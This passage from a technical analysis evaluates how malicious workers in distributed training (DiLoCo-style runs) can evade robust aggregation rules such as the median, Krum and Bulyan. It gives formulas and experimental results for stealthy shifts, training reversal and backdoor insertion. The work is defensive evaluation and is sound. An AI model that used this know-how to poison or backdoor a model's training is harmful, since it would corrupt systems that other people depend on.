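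The example also has an unusually large share of malicious workers, 48%. The main experiments had 51 workers, 12 of them malicious, which gives q = 14. The original formula yields z = 0.60 and the corrected one 0.36. Baruch and colleagues nevertheless used z = 1.5 on one dataset. They said they had reduced it from 1.75 to leave room for estimation errors, but 1.75 comes from the example with 24 malicious workers. On another dataset they used z = 1.0 with 20% malicious workers, for which the original and corrected formulas give 0.49 and 0.28.

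Baruch and colleagues point out that z rises with the number of workers if q stays at 2, but q stays at 2 only if the malicious share approaches a half as the network grows. If the malicious share α stays fixed instead, the corrected z converges to the value where Φ(z) = 1/(2(1 − α)). When a quarter of the workers are malicious, this gives z ≈ 0.43.

### Why the filters keep the shifted update

For the median, z matters less than the formula suggests. When 12 of 51 workers report high values, the median is the 26th lowest of the 39 honest values, about 0.4sⱼ above the honest mean. It stays there whether the attackers report values 1.5 or a million standard deviations above that mean. Raising z beyond roughly the corrected value of 0.36 does not get the attacker caught, but it does not move the median any further either.

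An evaluator needs to distinguish two distances. The malicious update lies z·s from the honest mean, but the model moves by c·s, the shift in the aggregation rule's output, where c depends on the rule and is often smaller than z.

A Little Is Enough tests a version of trimmed mean that averages the n − 2m values closest to the median, instead of dropping the m highest and m lowest. Once the malicious values pull the median upwards, many low honest values are further from it than the malicious ones are, so the rule discards those honest values and includes the malicious ones in the average.

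Krum compares whole updates, which helps the attacker when the model has very many parameters. An honest worker's deviation is then almost at right angles to the malicious shift, so the squared distance between the malicious update and an honest one is about s² + z²s². The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2s². For any z below 1, the malicious update is therefore closer to every honest update than the honest updates are to each other. Baruch and colleagues note that one malicious worker can be enough, since Krum outputs a single update.

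Several identical copies support each other, because the distance between them is zero. Adding up Krum's scores under the same assumptions shows that it picks a malicious copy when

z² < (n − 3)/(n − 2m − 1).

The limit on z is 1.29 for 8 workers, 2 of them malicious, and 1.36 for 51 workers, 12 of them malicious. Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected the malicious update at z = 1.5, slightly above both limits. A version of Krum that added up plain distances instead of squared ones would select it, though the discrepancy could have another cause. The discrepancy is a good reason to test the code that the run will use, not just the formula.

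Bulyan uses Krum to select n − 2m updates before trimming. If all the malicious copies survive the selection, their share rises from 12 out of 51 to 12 out of 27, or 44%. Discarding honest workers therefore weakens the trimming stage, which works around a median that the attacker has now pulled even further.

The shift is inconspicuous only in single parameters or in total distance. Suppose a million parameters have equal, independent noise. An update with z = 1 then lies a thousand standard deviations from the honest mean, measured along the direction of the malicious shift. A defender cannot easily use this in a single round, because the attacker can add to some parameters and subtract from others in a pattern that nobody else knows. Repeating the pattern makes it easier to find, so Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, track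 the sum of each worker's gradients over many steps.

### Damage to small image classifiers

Baruch and colleagues first measured how large a shift must be to hurt training. They made every worker malicious, used a plain mean, and recorded the best test accuracy for four values of z. The MNIST dataset contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

| z | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
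|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

Shifting every parameter by half a standard deviation was enough to halve the accuracy on CIFAR-10. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how much the workers disagree. Workers soon agree on the right direction on an easy task, but their updates differ more on a harder one, so the same z allows a larger change. In other words, R is higher on CIFAR-10. This is plausible, but digits are also so easy to classify that a model with badly placed parameters may still do well, and the accuracies alone don't show how much each effect contributes.

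A Little Is Enough then compares aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious workers and z = 1. The middle column of the next table gives the calculated shift in each rule's output, assuming normally distributed honest values and 10 malicious workers out of 51. The right-hand column gives the measured falls in accuracy. These must be percentages of the unattacked accuracy, 59.6%, rather than percentage points, because the largest is greater than 59.6.

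| Rule | Calculated shift of the output (c) | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 28% |
| Trimmed mean, nearest to the median | 0.5 | 45% |
| Bulyan | 0.8 | 52% |
| Krum | 1.0 | 66% |

The plain mean did best because it diluted the malicious updates with all the honest ones. The order of the other rules matches the calculated shifts. Krum's accuracy fell by 66% to about 20%, almost the same as when every worker was malicious at z = 1. This is expected if Krum picked a malicious update in nearly every round. A trimmed mean that drops the 10 highest and 10 lowest values would move by about 0.3 in the same setting, so the choice of trimmed-mean variant matters.

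The rules ranked in the same order on MNIST, with 12 malicious workers and z = 1.5. Krum was also vulnerable to much smaller groups, losing a third of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5% malicious workers. The plain mean is still unsafe, since a single crude attacker can set it to anything.

In the backdoor version of the attack, the malicious workers start from the estimated mean, train the model to respond to a trigger, and then clip each parameter to within z·sⱼ of the mean. Baruch and colleagues used z = 0.2, which is within even the corrected limit. Under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, images with a small bright square in the corner received the attacker's label almost always on MNIST and more than 80% of the time on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed on MNIST and fell moderately on CIFAR-10. The backdoor mostly failed against the plain mean at this setting, but on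 MNIST, raising z to 1 and giving the backdoor more weight in training made it work every time.

The backdoors needed a far smaller shift than the attacks on accuracy did. The conference version by Baruch and colleagues also covers CIFAR-100, a hundred-class version of the photograph task, where backdoors did reduce ordinary accuracy.

### The same formula with accumulated updates

The calculation of z depends only on n and m, not on the number of local steps. The formula also applies directly to pseudo-gradients. Baruch and colleagues describe workers that send their trained parameters. Subtracting these from the shared starting point to get pseudo-gradients reverses the sign of every deviation but doesn't change its size.

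H therefore affects the attack only through s and R. With a quarter of the workers malicious, the median moves by about 0.4s, or 0.4R times the length of the honest mean. In the simple model from the previous section, with g = 0.1, σ = 1 and no heterogeneity, the shift is 4 times the honest mean at H = 1, 0.4 times at H = 100 and 0.18 times at H = 500. With heterogeneity of ζ = 0.1, the shift at H = 500 is still 0.44 times the honest mean.

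The cosines measured in Douillard and colleagues' Streaming DiLoCo runs are much less favourable than those in this model. R was above 4.4 for most of training, so a median shift of 0.4s would be at least 1.8 times as long as the honest mean. The median of honest updates also has random error, but that error changes direction from round to round, while an attacker can keep the shift in the same direction.

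The role of R has some experimental support. Baruch and colleagues say the attack works only if the variance between workers is high enough. In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained on clothing images with added privacy noise and improved accuracy under this attack by using larger batches. A larger batch lowers R, and so do more local steps if their noise averages out. The 2021 experiments used single gradients, so they support the mechanism but do not show that it works over long rounds.

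### Are honest updates normal and independent?

A normal distribution is in one respect a better assumption for pseudo-gradients than for single gradients, because a sum of many independent terms tends towards it. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits the remaining error. *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (2023) applies the theorem to averages of data samples, in a form that limits the error in Φ to at most 0.4748ρ/√N for N independent terms, where ρ is the average cubed absolute deviation divided by the cube of the standard deviation. For terms that are already close to normal, ρ is about 1.6. Treating the local steps as the terms then gives a maximum error of 0.08 at H = 100 and 0.03 at H = 500.

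These limits are too loose to be conclusive. In the example with 24 malicious workers, only 8% of honest values lie beyond z = 1.43, so an error of 0.08 could double that share or reduce it to zero. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the theorem allows, but successive local steps are not independent, since each starts where the last one ended.

Heterogeneity is a more serious problem. Suppose half the honest workers train on prose and half on computer code, and their values for some parameter cluster tightly around μⱼ + d and μⱼ − d. The standard deviation is then about d, and hardly any honest value lies more than 1.43 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 8% in a normal distribution. DeMo's sparse messages break the normality assumption differently. In the earlier example, where 3 workers out of 10 send a coefficient and the aggregator fills in zeros for the rest, 30%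 of the values lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, compared with 16% in a normal distribution.

As for independence, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, write each worker's total movement over H steps as a mean plus noise, much as the previous section did. They point out that separate random data streams are enough to make the noise uncorrelated between workers. The means are equal only if the workers also draw data from the same distribution and start the round with their optimisers in the same state. DiLoCo does not meet the last condition exactly, because workers keep their own AdamW buffers between rounds. How much this affects s has to be measured, but the negative cosines late in the Streaming DiLoCo runs show that deviations can be far from independent.

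Belilovsky and colleagues also show that the inner optimiser changes how the noise is distributed across directions in parameter space. The evaluator should therefore not reuse sⱼ values from an AdamW run for a run with a different optimiser, even if H and the data are the same.

### Runs with 4 to 16 workers

The formula's biggest weakness in DiLoCo-style runs is the small number of workers. A normal distribution describes what proportion of a large population lies in the tail, and 8 workers are too few for that proportion to be reliable. In a group of four, no value can be more than 1.5 sample standard deviations from the group's own mean, whatever the distribution.

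The next table compares the formulas with the largest average shift that attackers can cause in the median. To find that shift, we place all the malicious values above the honest ones and compute the median from the expected positions of sorted normal values.

| Workers | Malicious | q | z, original formula | z, corrected formula | Largest average shift of the median (in sⱼ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
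| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.43 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 4 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 51 | 12 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 24 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 | 1.76 |

With 8 workers, 2 of them malicious, the attacker can move the median by 0.42sⱼ, the same shift as with 16 workers, although the corrected formula implies that it can't move the median at all. The formula fails because it only covers attacks in which the malicious value itself becomes the median. With few workers, the attacker does better by sending a more extreme value, so that an honest value on that side becomes the median. An evaluator who relied on the formula would badly underestimate the risk in small runs.

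*FedSECA* (2024) tests aggregation rules in a similar setting, with 5 or 7 workers, 2 of them malicious. Each worker trains for a full pass over its data with AdamW between synchronisations, which on CIFAR-10 would be about 156 local steps if the workers had equal amounts of data. The z computed from worker counts proved "ineffective" with so few workers, so the experiments used z ≈ 1.

With 5 workers on CIFAR-10, that was enough to ruin the model. The F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.10 under the plain mean, from 0.88 to 0.14 under the geometric median, from 0.89 to 0.04 under the trimmed mean and from 0.76 to 0.02 under Krum. The trimmed mean offered little protection because it dropped only one value at each end, which left one of the two malicious values in. Krum also offered little protection because its score used only one nearest neighbour,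 and the two malicious updates were almost identical.

With 7 workers on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the same attack did almost no harm. The plain mean went from 0.98 to 0.97, and the trimmed mean and the geometric median stayed at 0.97. Krum improved from 0.54 to 0.98. Without an attack, Krum outputs a single worker's update, which works poorly when the workers have images from different regions. The malicious update was the average of all the honest ones plus a shift, which apparently worked much better for this task than any one worker's update.

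The two tasks differed in more than the number of workers. The EuroSAT model started from pretrained weights and used a learning rate a hundred times lower, so it had less to learn and the attack could do less damage. The experiments show that z ≈ 1 can wreck training with accumulated updates and few workers, even under a plain mean. They do not show whether training with single gradients would have held up better, because H did not vary.

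Small runs also make the attack harder for someone who cannot see the honest updates. Such an attacker has to estimate the honest mean from updates that the m malicious workers compute honestly, and the estimate has an error of typical length s/√m, or 0.71s for two workers. In the Krum calculation this error adds 1/m to z², so with 2 attackers out of 8 the limit on z falls from 1.29 to 1.08. Two updates also give only a very rough estimate of each sⱼ, and one gives none. The attacker could improve the estimates by combining several rounds, since the spread probably changes slowly, or by training extra copies of the model, each needing the full amount of computation. A NeurIPS reviewer asked what share of workers would be representative enough for such estimates, and pointed out that A Little Is Enough did not state whether the 12 malicious workers in its experiments could see the others'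 data.

### Choosing z for a test

Studies that test against A Little Is Enough use very different values of the multiplier z. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) gives a range of 0 to 1, while *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) sets z = 1.5 with 30% malicious workers. A claim that a rule withstands the attack means little without z, n and m. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) more sensibly tries −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 and keeps whichever moves the aggregate furthest from the honest mean.

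An evaluator can do the same with the honest updates saved from the sweep over H:

1. Draw n − m honest updates at random from the roughly 20 simulated workers.
2. Compute μⱼ and sⱼ from all 20, and add m copies of the malicious update for each z between about 0.25 and 2.
3. Apply the aggregation rule, and measure how far its output has moved along the direction of the malicious shift, compared with its output when m more honest updates take the place of the malicious ones.
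4. Divide by s to get c, average it over many random draws, and keep the largest value over all z.

This does not assume normality, and it captures any correlations between parameters. For a full-sized model the sorting and distance calculations take some time, but they need no further training. The evaluator should repeat the procedure for each checkpoint and each value of H, because if the shape of the honest distribution changes, c can change too. Multiplying c by R then gives the shift in one round as a fraction of the honest update.

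## Checking for inner-product manipulation

A shift undoes training most when it points directly against the honest mean, μ. If the shift is also longer than μ, the model moves in the opposite direction to the one the honest workers were taking it. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) used this idea to build an attack they called inner-product manipulation. The inner product of two vectors is positive when the angle between them is below 90 degrees and negative when it is above.

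### Close to the mean but pointing the wrong way

A small step lowers the loss only if the aggregate has a positive inner product with the true gradient. Limiting the distance between the two does not ensure this, because when the true gradient is shorter than the limit, an aggregate pointing in the opposite direction can still be within it. Xie and colleagues therefore proposed a test that an aggregation rule passes if its expected output never has a negative inner product with the true gradient, whatever the malicious workers send.

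Xie and colleagues directed this criticism at most earlier robust rules, but it does not fully apply to Krum, whose guarantee covers direction when R is below its threshold. Their better point is that the mean gradient approaches zero as training converges while the noise remains, so R eventually exceeds any threshold.

In the attack, every malicious worker sends −ε times the average of the honest updates, with ε > 0. If that average is close to μ, the malicious update lies (1 + ε)‖μ‖ from the honest mean, or (1 + ε)/R in units of s. With ε = 10, the malicious update is conspicuous at R = 1, where it lies 11s from the mean, but at R = 10 it is only 1.1s away.

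μ is the true gradient for single gradients, but for pseudo-gradients it becomes less aligned with the synchronised update as H grows, as Horoi and colleagues warn. The steps are also long enough that the loss can rise even when the inner product with μ is positive. A positive inner product is therefore weaker reassurance than it is with single gradients, though a negative one is still a clear sign that the attack has worked.

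### Reversing the median

Xie and colleagues' theorem on the coordinate-wise median concerns the worst case, in which h honest workers face h − 1 malicious ones. It assumes that all honest updates have the same mean and that every parameter has a standard deviation of at least σ. If every coordinate of the mean is smaller in size than

σ/√(h − 1),

the attackers can make the inner product negative. For each parameter, they send values beyond all the honest ones, on the side opposite to the sign of the mean. The median is then the most extreme honest value on that side, which may well have the wrong sign.

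In their example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, which came from an honest worker but still moves the model in the wrong direction.

With 13 honest workers out of 25, the limit is 0.29σ. Because this limit applies to every parameter, R must be above √(h − 1), or about 3.5, which means an honest cosine below 1/h. Guerraoui and colleagues list an older guarantee for the median that requires R below 1/√h, or 0.28. Neither result covers values of R between 0.28 and 3.5. If honest values follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 13 is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, so reversal can start at an R of 0.6.

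The theorem as stated is wrong for very lopsided distributions. Suppose each honest worker sends 0 with probability 99% and 1 otherwise. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.1, which satisfies the condition for 13 honest workers. But no honest value is negative, so 12 attackers can never make the median negative. The inequality in the proof does hold when the mean and standard deviation are those of the honest values received in a particular round, so the evaluator should use those. DeMo's sparse messages can be this lopsided, and the resulting median of zero stops progress without reversing it.

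A smaller malicious group has less control. With 5 malicious workers out of 25, the median can move to the eighth most extreme of the 20 honest values, about 0.31sⱼ from the mean. Writing c for this 0.31, the inner product of the median with μ is roughly

‖μ‖² − c·Σ|μⱼ|sⱼ,

where the sum runs over all parameters. It can be negative only if R is above 1/c, here about 3.2, and that is enough only if the spread in each parameter is proportional to the size of its mean. Suppose one parameter has a mean of 1, another 99 have a mean of 0, and all have a standard deviation of 1. R is then 10, but the inner product is still 0.69, because most of the spread is in parameters that carry no signal. The attackers can make those 99 parameters drift, but they cannot reverse the one that matters.

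A single R therefore gives too little information about the median. Belilovsky and colleagues similarly point out that, in honest training, two sets of updates can have the same total variance but very different variance in their worst direction. They show that even a perfect version of Adam's rescaling, which gives every parameter equal variance, leaves the correlations between parameters in place. The evaluator should compute Σ|μⱼ|sⱼ/‖μ‖² from the saved updates and compare it with 1/c. Estimating the means from few workers adds noise that inflates Σ|μⱼ|, so the evaluator should simulate as many workers as possible.

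The median attack does not hide by staying close to the honest updates. Its crude version uses very large values, so a distance filter would remove it before it reached the median.

### Making Krum choose a reversed update

Krum outputs one of the updates it receives, so the attacker needs the reversed update to win. The theorem again takes the worst case, n − 2m = 3, and makes four further assumptions:

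- All honest updates have the same expected value.
- Every honest update lies within ‖x̄‖ of the honest average x̄.
- Any two honest updates are at least β apart, and ε‖x̄‖ is no larger than β.
- The number of honest workers is greater than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

Krum then outputs −εx̄, which the proof shows by comparing the scores of malicious and honest updates. A malicious update is at zero distance from its own copies, so only two honest neighbours add to its score, each at most (2 + ε)‖x̄‖ away. Every neighbour of an honest update is at least ε‖x̄‖ away. With enough workers, the honest update's many moderate distances add up to more than the malicious update's two large ones.

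For ε = 0.5, the formula requires more than 52 honest workers, so the smallest such network has 53 honest and 50 malicious workers. For ε = 1, it requires more than 20, so 21 honest and 18 malicious workers suffice. Few DiLoCo-style runs have that many workers. When nearly half the workers are malicious, the operator also faces problems other than the choice of rule.

The theorem's conditions are much stricter than the attack needs to succeed. In Xie and colleagues' one-parameter example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious workers send −0.1. Krum gives the malicious value a score of 0.0244 and the best honest value 0.0304, so it picks −0.1. The attack works even though there are far too few workers for the theorem, the honest value of 0.5 is too far from the average, and two honest values are too close together.

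The two theorems place opposite conditions on honest spread. The median result requires R above √(h − 1), while the Krum result limits R to about 1. If longer rounds reduced R from 10 to 1 in a 25-worker run, the median theorem would stop applying and the Krum theorem's condition on spread could start to hold. The longer rounds could then expose an operator who had chosen Krum to avoid the attack on the median.

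It would be a mistake to conclude that a wide spread protects Krum. The limit on R makes the proof work, but the attack doesn't need it. The calculation for A Little Is Enough also applies here, with z = (1 + ε)/R, provided that honest deviations are nearly at right angles to each other and to μ. Krum then picks a malicious copy when

R > (1 + ε)·√((n − 2m − 1)/(n − 3)).

With 25 workers, 5 of them malicious, and ε = 0.1, this means R above 0.88. With 8 workers, 2 of them malicious, the limit is 0.85. A larger R makes the attack easier and allows a larger ε, so the reversed step can be longer. If longer rounds reduce R, they help both rules, but R has to fall much further before Krum is safe.

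### Experiments with 25 workers

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a network of four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Each of the 25 workers computed a gradient on 50 images per step. Once training had made some progress, the researchers began replacing some of the honest gradients at every step with −ε times the average of the rest. They picked the gradients to replace at random, 12 per step when testing the median and 11 when testing Krum. They ran each experiment ten times and compared the results with training without an attack.

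| ε | Median, 12 malicious | Krum, 11 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Withstood the attack | Not tested |
| 0 | Stopped making progress | Not tested |
| 0.1 | Failed | Failed |
| 0.5 | Not tested | Failed |
| 1 | Not tested | Failed |
| 10 | Failed | Withstood the attack |

At ε = 0, the result occurs because the twelve malicious workers send zero for every parameter, so the median is exactly zero wherever honest values lie on both sides of zero. At ε = 0.1, the median is usually the malicious value for the same reason, and the model moves slowly backwards. The attack on the median can therefore use small values as well as large ones when nearly half the workers are malicious. With ε = 0.1, a malicious update is only 1.1‖μ‖ from the honest mean, which is within s whenever R is above 1.1.

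Krum's results also fit the distance calculation. After accounting for noise in the honest average, the formula predicts that Krum fails at ε = 1 if R is above about 0.6, and at ε = 10 only if R is above about 7. An R between these values, which is plausible for gradients from 50 images, would explain why Krum failed at ε = 1 but not at ε = 10.

These experiments corrected a misleading impression from earlier ones. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against a very long reversed gradient, which Krum rejects. Yin and colleagues had tested the median by changing malicious workers' labels from each digit d to 9 − d. Xie and colleagues think this probably put the malicious values on both sides of the honest ones, so their effects largely cancelled. A rule can pass at one value of ε and fail at another, so the evaluator should try values from about 0.1 to 10.

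The malicious share was 48% for the median and 44% for Krum, close to the theoretical maximum for each rule. The experiments therefore show that the attack can work, but they provide little evidence about runs with 10% or 20% malicious workers. They also used single gradients throughout.

Guerraoui and colleagues tested a smaller share of malicious workers, 3 or 6 out of 15, on clothing images. They compared inner-product manipulation with A Little Is Enough under privacy noise, and A Little Is Enough did more damage. Krum, the median, Bulyan and MDA performed about equally well against inner-product manipulation with 3 malicious workers and less privacy noise. With 6 malicious workers and more noise, the rules differed widely and MDA did best. Each worker applied momentum of 0.99 before sending, so a message combined roughly the last hundred gradients and was in that sense an accumulated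 update. But the workers synchronised at every step, so they could not drift apart as they do in DiLoCo.

### A filtered mean and the condition αR > 1

The plain mean gives the simplest calculation. If a proportion α of workers send −εμ and the rest send μ on average, the output is

(1 − α)μ − αεμ = [1 − α(1 + ε)]μ.

If malicious workers send −ε times the honest mean, the average of all updates reverses direction when ε exceeds (1 − α)/α, where α is the fraction of workers that are malicious. With 20% malicious workers, the malicious updates have to be more than four times as long as the honest mean.

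A natural defence is to discard updates that are further than s from the honest mean and average the others. A reversed update is (1 + ε)‖μ‖ away, so it passes only if 1 + ε is at most R. To reverse the mean, 1 + ε must be greater than 1/α. Both can be true only if

αR > 1.

| Malicious share (α) | ε must exceed | R must exceed | Honest cosine must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 20 | 0.002 |
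| 10% | 9 | 10 | 0.010 |
| 12.5% | 7 | 8 | 0.015 |
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 0.038 |
| 25% | 3 | 4 | 0.059 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.138 |

The condition covers more than this one attack. An update within s of the honest mean can move the average by at most αs, so if αs is smaller than ‖μ‖, no such update can make the average's expected inner product with μ negative. An attacker can still slow training by moving the average the full αs against μ, which removes a proportion αR of the honest progress. With α = 0.2 and R = 3, only 40% is left.

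In the simple model with g = 0.1, σ = 1 and no heterogeneity, R is 10/√H, so 20% malicious workers can cause reversal only when H is below 4. With rounds of 100 steps, αR is 0.2. Only large heterogeneity changes this result. If the lasting offset ζ in each worker's gradient is more than five times as long as the mean gradient, αR stays above 1 however long the round.

The exact threshold depends on how the operator builds the filter. In practice, the operator doesn't know the honest mean. If the filter measures distances from the average of all updates instead, the attackers pull that average towards themselves, which multiplies their distance from it by 1 − α. With α = 0.2 and the same radius, R then has to exceed only 4.

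The attacker doesn't know μ either, which matters a great deal in small runs. Suppose it averages k honest updates to estimate μ and sends −ε times the result. Multiplying the estimate by ε also multiplies its error. The squared distance from the honest mean becomes (1 + ε)²‖μ‖² + ε²s²/k, and reversal within a radius of s requires

1/(αR)² + ((1 − α)/α)²/k < 1.

For α = 0.2 this condition is 25/R² + 16/k < 1, so k must be greater than 16 whatever R is. In a run with 10 workers, 2 of them malicious, the attackers cannot reverse a filtered mean using only one round's updates, even if they can see all of them. With 50 workers, 10 of them malicious, attackers who see the 40 honest updates need R above about 6.5 to reverse the mean, and attackers who see only their own updates cannot reverse it at any R.

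A looser filter weakens this protection. At a radius of 1.5s, two attackers who see 8 honest updates can succeed if R is above 10. If the honest direction changes slowly, attackers can also improve their estimate by using the published model's movement over earlier rounds. Krum is less affected by errors in the estimate, because an ε of 0.1 shrinks the error along with everything else.

### Where DiLoCo-style runs stand

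The next table shows the three calculations for a run with 25 workers, 5 of them malicious. The calculations assume that the attacker knows μ, that honest values are normally distributed and, for the median, that the spread in each parameter is proportional to its mean.

| Rule | Reversal possible when R exceeds | Honest cosine below |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, ε = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Median | 3.2 | 0.09 |
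| Mean after a filter with radius s | 5 | 0.04 |

In Douillard and colleagues' Streaming DiLoCo runs, the cosine between workers began at about 0.1 and was near zero for most of training. If a 25-worker run had the same cosines, an attacker could reverse Krum from the start. At R = 3, ε could be as high as about 2 even allowing for noise in the honest average, so the model would move backwards twice as fast as the honest mean would have moved it forwards. The attacker could not quite reverse the median at the start, but might be able to afterwards. For the filtered mean, the long middle stretch is inconclusive, because a cosine that rounds to 0.0 could be 0.045, above the limit of 0.038, or 0.005, far below it. With 25% malicious workers the limit is 0.059, so any cosine that rounds to 0.0 is below it.

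The cosines come from two honest workers, each with half the data, and a run with 25 workers would have different batches and heterogeneity. They are also averages over all parameters, whereas reversing the median depends on how signal and noise are distributed across the parameters. The negative cosines towards the end give no value of R to compare with the limits.

In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues compared pseudo-gradients from 8 workers at H = 250, 500 and 1,000. The pseudo-gradients were more similar when rounds were longer, whether the data was divided randomly or each worker had a different cluster of text. They suggest that longer rounds average out the noise, though weight decay, which moves all workers the same way, may account for part of the increase in similarity. The result still supports the view that R falls as H rises, at least in this range, and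 a lower R makes reversal harder. It doesn't show how an H of 250 compares with single gradients.

Agreement also depended on how the data was divided. As the learning rate fell towards the end of training, similarity rose between workers with randomly divided data but not between workers with different clusters. With clustered data, the length of the averaged pseudo-gradient fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of workers. If the workers had shared a strong common direction, the average would have kept most of its length. For 8 workers, this pattern suggests an R well above √8, or 2.8, unless the change in clusters itself shortened the common movement. One malicious worker out of 8 needs R above 8 to reverse a filtered mean, so the measurement also doesn't settle whether that attack would work. With an R well above 2.8, however, the attacker could easily manipulate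 Krum.

An evaluator can check a particular run with the updates saved from the sweep over H. For each of several values of ε, the evaluator adds m copies of −ε times the honest average, applies the aggregation rule, and takes the inner product of its output with μ. The estimate of μ must come from simulated workers whose updates did not go into the rule. Otherwise the output and the estimate share noise, which makes the inner product look more positive than it is. Splitting 20 simulated workers this way leaves about 10 for the rule and 10 for the estimate, which is few when R is large, so the evaluator should average over many random splits. The evaluator can then apply the output to the saved model and measure the loss to see whether a step with a positive inner product is still harmful because of its length.

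Reversed updates are the most efficient way to reverse the direction of a filtered mean, but their own direction makes them easy to recognise. The copies are identical, and at R = 5 their cosine with honest updates is about −0.2, compared with 0.04 between honest updates. An attacker can disguise them with noise, which uses up some of the distance the filter allows, or search for a direction that does more damage within the same distance.

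## Searching for the largest undetected shift: min-max and min-sum

In A Little Is Enough, a formula sets the length of the malicious shift, and in inner-product manipulation the attacker picks it by choosing ε. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, let the honest updates determine the length instead. Their attacker picks a harmful direction, then searches for the largest shift in that direction that still keeps the malicious update among the honest ones. The malicious update is

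x̄ + γp,

where x̄ is the average of the honest updates that the attacker knows, p is the direction and γ is the multiple to search for. All the malicious workers send the same update. Ideally the attacker would optimise p and γ together to push the aggregate as far as possible from x̄, but robust rules sort and select updates, which makes that problem hard to solve. Fixing p leaves a search over a single number.

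### The constraints and the search

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can run it privately and look for the γ that does most to the output. Min-max and min-sum are for attackers who don't know the rule. They replace it with a condition on distances that most rules should respect:

- Under min-max, the malicious update may be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
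- Under min-sum, the attacker adds up the squared distances from the malicious update to all the honest ones. The total may be no larger than the same total for the worst honest worker.

To find γ, the attacker starts with a large value and checks the condition, then lowers γ if the update fails and raises it if the update passes. The step halves each time, and the search stops when γ barely changes. In the published pseudocode, the reductions add up to only half the starting value, so a search that starts at 50 can never get below 25. An evaluator who copies the pseudocode should double its step size.

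The search is not actually necessary. For any point y, the squared distances to h honest updates add up to h‖y − x̄‖² plus a constant that doesn't depend on y. The min-sum condition therefore says that the malicious update may be as far from the honest average as the farthest honest update is, in any direction. For min-max, let D be the largest distance between two honest updates, let aᵢ = x̄ − xᵢ, and give p unit length. Each honest update then sets a limit of

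γ ≤ −p·aᵢ + √((p·aᵢ)² + D² − ‖aᵢ‖²),

and the attacker has to respect the smallest of these.

### Three harmful directions

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three directions:

- The reversed average, −x̄/‖x̄‖, points directly against the honest updates.
- The negative standard deviation, whose value for parameter j is −sⱼ, puts most of the shift where honest workers disagree most.
- The negative sign, −sign(x̄), pushes every parameter by the same amount against its average.

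Two of these directions reproduce earlier attacks. With the reversed average, the malicious update is −εx̄ with ε = γ/‖x̄‖ − 1, which is inner-product manipulation. With the negative standard deviation, the attack is A Little Is Enough with z = γ. Min-max and min-sum add a way to choose the length of the perturbation.

The most harmful direction depended on the task. On CIFAR-10, an attack tailored to multi-Krum reduced accuracy by 36.8 percentage points with the negative standard deviation, 16.3 with the negative sign and 14.2 with the reversed average. On MNIST, the negative sign worked best, and the reversed average improved Krum's accuracy by 4.7 points. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes, the reversed average was the most harmful against every rule.

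The negative standard deviation can work better than directly reversing x̄, even though it ignores which way the honest workers are moving. One likely reason is that all its entries have the same sign in every round, so the shifts add up, whereas the direction of a noisy x̄ changes from round to round.

An attacker can find the best direction in advance. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr simulated a small training run using only the malicious workers' data, and the directions ranked in the same order as in the full run. An evaluator should test all three directions, since there is no reason to expect the ranking for image classifiers to hold for language models.

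### The allowed shift when honest updates are alike

Suppose there are h honest updates, xᵢ = μ + eᵢ, whose deviations eᵢ all have length s and are at right angles to each other and to the direction p. These assumptions nearly hold in a model with very many parameters and independent noise.

Any two honest updates are then √2·s apart. Each is s√(1 − 1/h) from the average, slightly less than s because the average contains a little of every deviation. The squared distance from the malicious update to any honest one is γ² + s²(1 − 1/h), and min-max requires this to be at most 2s². The largest shift is therefore

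γ = s√(1 + 1/h) for min-max.

The min-sum limit is the distance from the average to the farthest honest update, which here is the same for all of them:

γ = s√(1 − 1/h) for min-sum.

With 6 honest workers, these limits are 1.08s and 0.91s. With 40, they are 1.01s and 0.99s. When honest updates are alike, both attacks therefore produce a shift about as long as that of A Little Is Enough with z = 1. This shift is about R times as long as the honest mean. Longer rounds reduce R when the noise averages out, so searching for the largest shift does not by itself make long rounds more dangerous.

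An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can use a larger shift than these limits allow. For example, with 8 workers, 2 of them malicious, and under the same assumptions, Krum picks a malicious copy at any shift up to 1.35s from the honest average, while min-max stops at 1.08s.

### When one honest update is unusually large

Min-max and min-sum depend on the most extreme honest workers rather than typical ones. The next table shows this effect for 10 honest workers, with p again at right angles to all the deviations.

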